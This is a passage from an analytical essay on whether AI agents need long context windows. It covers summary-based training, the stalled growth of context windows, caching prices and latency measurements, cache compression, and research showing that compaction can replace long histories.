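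RECAP also uses long contexts in a way the essay doesn't mention. To make the comparison, the model must process the old history and the new work together, which can be nearly twice the length of its working window. Developers could thus train with long contexts to produce models that need only short ones afterwards. But the method assumes that the original history is a good guide. Ho and Denain note that models can dwell on earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so much that users start a new chat. A summary that left those mistakes out might improve the work, but RECAP would penalise it for changing the model's behaviour, though the reward for finishing the task might outweigh the penalty.

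The rollouts in these experiments are still far shorter than tasks lasting weeks or months would require. They reach at most about 320,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth of what a model could write in a week at 50 tokens a second, and allow no more than three summaries. The largest companies may train on much longer rollouts. A month-long task could require hundreds of summaries, each based on the one before, so a detail left out of an early summary would stay lost unless the model had saved it elsewhere.

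## Have context windows grown as expected, and what does it cost to fill them?

The forecast in Ho and Denain's Epoch AI essay is based on the 30-fold yearly growth in context windows that Epoch AI reported in 2025. That growth has since stopped. The leading models of late 2026 accept about 1 million tokens, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the essay came out.

### What the trend measured

Epoch AI collected the context window lengths of 123 models and kept those that were among the ten longest on their release date. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of window length, which gave a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold growth per year. The data begin in May 2023, so the first ten models all qualified, including a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a window of only 4,000 tokens. This lowers the start of the line and makes it steeper.

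The record for context window size rose quickly and then almost stopped rising. Claude 2 reached 100,000 tokens in July 2023, Claude 2.1 reached 200,000 that November, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 2 million by May 2024. Over the following year, the only model in the table to exceed that was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 10 million.

Llama 4 Scout also shows why window length can mislead. Epoch AI used two benchmarks to estimate each model's usable context length, the longest input it can handle with at least 80% accuracy. Fiction.liveBench tests understanding of long stories, and MRCR tests whether a model can retrieve one passage from a long conversation that contains similar ones. Scout's accuracy fell to 80% at 464 tokens, about a page of text, compared with about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

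By this measure the top models improved more than 250-fold in nine months, which matches the fitted trend. The best single score rose 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 to 877,000. Both growth figures are uncertain. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the top score is partly an extrapolation, and the next best model reached only 142,000. Two entries for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ ninefold. On a harder setting of MRCR, with seven distracting passages instead of one, even the June version scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

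Even so, usable length has probably kept improving. In March 2026, Latent Space's *Context Drought* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on a newer version of MRCR. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but this one suggests that the best models can now retrieve information from most of their window.

### Growth since the essay

Ho and Denain thought growth at even "a fraction of this pace" would be fast enough. Their two main targets were 40 million tokens of text and 10 billion tokens of screen recordings. Starting from 1 million tokens, reaching a target takes ln(target ÷ 1 million) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor) years.

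| Target | At 30-fold a year | At 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 billion tokens | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |

Context windows barely grew in the fifteen months after the essay. At the faster rate they would have reached 70 million tokens, and at the slower one 4 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of 1 million tokens, Epoch AI gives 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and the Chinese model that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes supports 1 million. The main change is that million-token windows became ordinary. Claude's default had been 200,000 tokens for years, and in March 2026 Anthropic dropped its extra charge for longer prompts.

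In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (December 2025), Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that frontier models' context windows would stay around 1 million tokens. He noted that Google's largest window had shrunk from 2 million tokens to 1 million, and that GPT-5.2's was smaller than GPT-4.1's. He expected little growth because longer windows run into the limits of attention, and shorter ones are cheaper and work just as well for most current tasks.

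Latent Space blames a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Its writer offered to bet that windows would not rise meaningfully above 1 million tokens within two years, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that they would become 100 times longer. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that computing capacity is scarce too. If all of Nvidia's latest chips at the end of 2025 had served Kimi K2.6, they could have produced 20 billion tokens a second in response to prompts of 8,000 tokens. With prompts 16 times longer, at 128,000 tokens, they could have produced only 500 million a second, a 40-fold drop. Capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand perhaps 10-fold, so a company that offers much longer contexts has to turn away much other business.

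Developers could have offered longer windows if they had been willing to pay for them. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that took in 10 million tokens but, according to Ho and Denain, did not release it because of the cost.

### The price of rereading

An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) normally sends its whole history to the provider at every step. The provider can keep the KV cache from the previous step and charge less for the tokens it has already processed. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $6.25 per million tokens to read them and store them for five minutes, then $0.50 per million to reuse them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, lists a cached price of $0.20.

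| Context | First reading, Opus 5 | Each later step, Opus 5 | Each later step, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | $6.25 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| 40 million tokens | $250 | $20 | $8 |
| 10 billion tokens | $62,500 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Only the first row describes something currently for sale; the others assume that the price per token would stay the same. On that assumption, an agent that took 200 steps a day with 40 million tokens of experience in its context would cost $4,000 a day with Opus 5 and $1,600 with Fable 5.2, excluding the cost of its output. The cache also expires after five minutes, or an hour at a higher price, so an agent left idle overnight would incur the cost of the first reading again each morning.

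These prices are falling quickly. Within 2026, the price per million cached tokens fell from $1 for Claude Fable 5 to $0.25 for Fable 5.1 and $0.20 for Fable 5.2. Another fivefold cut would lower the cost of a step with 40 million tokens to $1.60, which many businesses might accept, but a step with 10 billion would still cost $400.

Even when the price per token is flat, the total cost of a long task grows with the square of the number of steps, because the agent rereads its history at each step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the agent rereads about *kn*²/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 1,000 new tokens per step, it rereads 500 million tokens over 1,000 steps, which costs $250 at Opus 5's price. A task of 10,000 steps would cost $25,000. If the agent compacted its history whenever it reached 100,000 tokens, it would reread about 50,000 tokens per step on average, and the two tasks would cost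 roughly $25 and $250.

Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, compacts the history by default before it reaches 272,000 tokens, the length above which OpenAI doubles its input price. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the history grow to a million tokens, and most Claude models cost the same per token up to that length.

### Waiting for the first word

In the timing study that suggested Claude relies less on full attention than GPT-5.6, Epoch AI sent 262 requests to four models, using prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens taken from Project Gutenberg books, and asked each time for the single word "OK". Near the start of every prompt it put a new random number, which prevented the provider from reusing stored results for the text that followed. It also shuffled long and short prompts so that busy periods wouldn't distort the comparison. It then fitted the delay before the first word, in seconds, to

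delay = *α* + *βx* + *γx*²

where *x* is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A large *γ* means that the delay curves upwards, as one would expect from full attention.

The fitted *γ* was 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 10.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 5 also looked roughly linear, but its delays varied so much that the data don't rule out a curve like Terra's. The curves for Terra and Sonnet imply these delays:

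| Prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 14 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 10 million tokens | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 40 million tokens | 3.6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 10 billion tokens | 25 years | 36 hours |

The difference hardly matters at the context lengths the companies sell. Epoch AI extended its curves to 10 million tokens and called this a stress test, since real systems might behave differently there. The last two rows go much further and are only arithmetic, but they show that 10 billion tokens is infeasible for any model with a substantial quadratic term. Even the linear model would need a day and a half to process that much experience before it could start work.

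OpenAI may be moving in Anthropic's direction. GPT-6.1 Sol had a *γ* of 4.8, down from 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol, though GPT-6 Astra's was still 11.6. GPT-6.1 Sol took a second longer to respond than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens, but 2.3 seconds less at 850,000.

Epoch AI concludes that the way serving costs grow with context length could determine how agents handle memory. If costs stay linear at greater lengths, it may become economical to keep more of an agent's history in its context and rely on the model to use it. If costs are quadratic, separate memory systems and aggressive compaction will probably make more sense. However, the study measured delay, and a provider's costs also depend on how much memory each user's cache takes up.

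### A smaller cache

That memory has shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model that stores 890 bytes per token for attention over the whole context, or 890 megabytes for a million tokens. This is about a quarter of what its predecessor needed, and DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much. Most of the latest reduction comes from sharing the same stored keys and values across several layers and storing each number in four bits. To write a token, the model scores the stored entries and uses only the most relevant ones, along with a short stretch of recent text.

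At this rate, 40 million tokens would take 36 gigabytes, and the rack of 72 Nvidia chips from Epoch AI's analysis could hold more than 300 such contexts. A context of 10 billion tokens would take 8.9 terabytes, or two thirds of one rack, while Kimi K2.6's cache for the same context would fill 26 racks. Memory alone therefore no longer seems to rule out the smaller of Ho and Denain's targets. The shortage explanation is also harder to defend, because developers have cut the memory per token without offering longer windows, though they may have used the savings to serve more people.

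Computation would still grow with context length. DeepSeek's model needs only a quarter more arithmetic per generated token at 1 million tokens of context than at 4,000. If the extra work kept growing in proportion to length, each token would take about 11 times as much arithmetic at 40 million tokens as at 4,000, and 2,500 times as much at 10 billion. The model supports only 1 million tokens, and a cache compressed this much might lose details that matter in longer histories.

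Some of the cache may not need to be in fast memory. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a component that predicts which parts of the context the model will need next. With 13.5% of the usual cache in the chips' memory, average accuracy on three long-context benchmarks was 77.5%, slightly above the 76.9% with the full cache. Performance collapsed with only the most recent parts or a random tenth. A model may therefore need access to a long history but use only a small part of it at any moment, which raises the question of whether the history has to be in the context.

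### Doing without long contexts

Agents already work on tasks far longer than their context windows. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work using its own notes, although its window holds only 1 million. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia argue in *You don't need long context* (2026) that models could do the same work with much smaller windows.

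Epoch AI first measured the cost of long contexts on rented Nvidia chips. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Longer contexts need larger caches, which leave room for fewer users at once, so each user bears more of the cost of running the chips.

Belcak and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of multi-step tasks, first with the full history and then with compaction at limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compaction changed Opus's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and GPT's by between −3.3 and +4.4. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most five of 22 settings. In the most extreme version, the agent started a fresh context after every action. Opus did as well as before on SWE-bench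 Verified and better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while GPT's accuracy fell by 2.0 and 3.3 points respectively.

The best summaries repeated the original task almost word for word, recorded the current plan, and kept only facts that later steps would need. Summaries that recounted everything that had happened worked less well. According to the paper, though, choosing what to keep is harder when a person is giving feedback, because they may later ask about something the summary left out. Patel's lost optimisation in Claude Code is a similar case.

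For long documents, they put the text in files and let the agent search it and read short passages, instead of giving the model all the text at once. Opus's score rose from 67.1% to 92.0% on BABILong, which hides facts in up to a million tokens of book text, and from 70.1% to about 80% on LOONG, a set of questions about several reports or papers. These gains suggest that models still use a full window rather badly, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. On LOONG, the searching agent wrote about 17 times as much as the model given the full text, so some of its advantage may come from extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, where Opus wrote about the same amount either way, its accuracy barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.6%.

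The savings are less certain than the accuracy results. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction makes long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but they assume that providers charge less for short contexts. At actual list prices, the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified rose from $168 to $203 with the tightest limit, because the model had to write summaries and process more new text. Providers may move towards the pricing they assume. According to MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026), the small Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts above 100,000 tokens.

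Weaker models also cope less well with a small context window. All five smaller open-weight models in the study lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified at the 16,000-token limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

Most of the paper's long tasks weren't very long, which is the larger problem for its title. On the three software and command-line benchmarks, full histories had a median length of only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the 48,000-token limit, the typical task finished without any compaction. Some histories did reach 130,000 to 200,000 tokens, but even these are short compared with a week of work. The results are good evidence that today's coding agents seldom need a million tokens, but they are weak evidence about agents that have to draw on months of experience, since none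 of the tasks required that.

Belcak and colleagues accept that compaction can destroy information. An agent that tosses a coin thousands of times cannot recover every result from a summary of fixed length. They propose saving the complete history in a file that the agent can search when necessary. Storing even 10 billion tokens of experience this way would be fairly cheap, and search should work well for account numbers, past decisions and the reasons behind them. But the agent has to know what to search for. An accountant may have learned from thousands of invoices which ones are likely to be wrong, but if none of the invoices states the pattern, a search has no passage to find.
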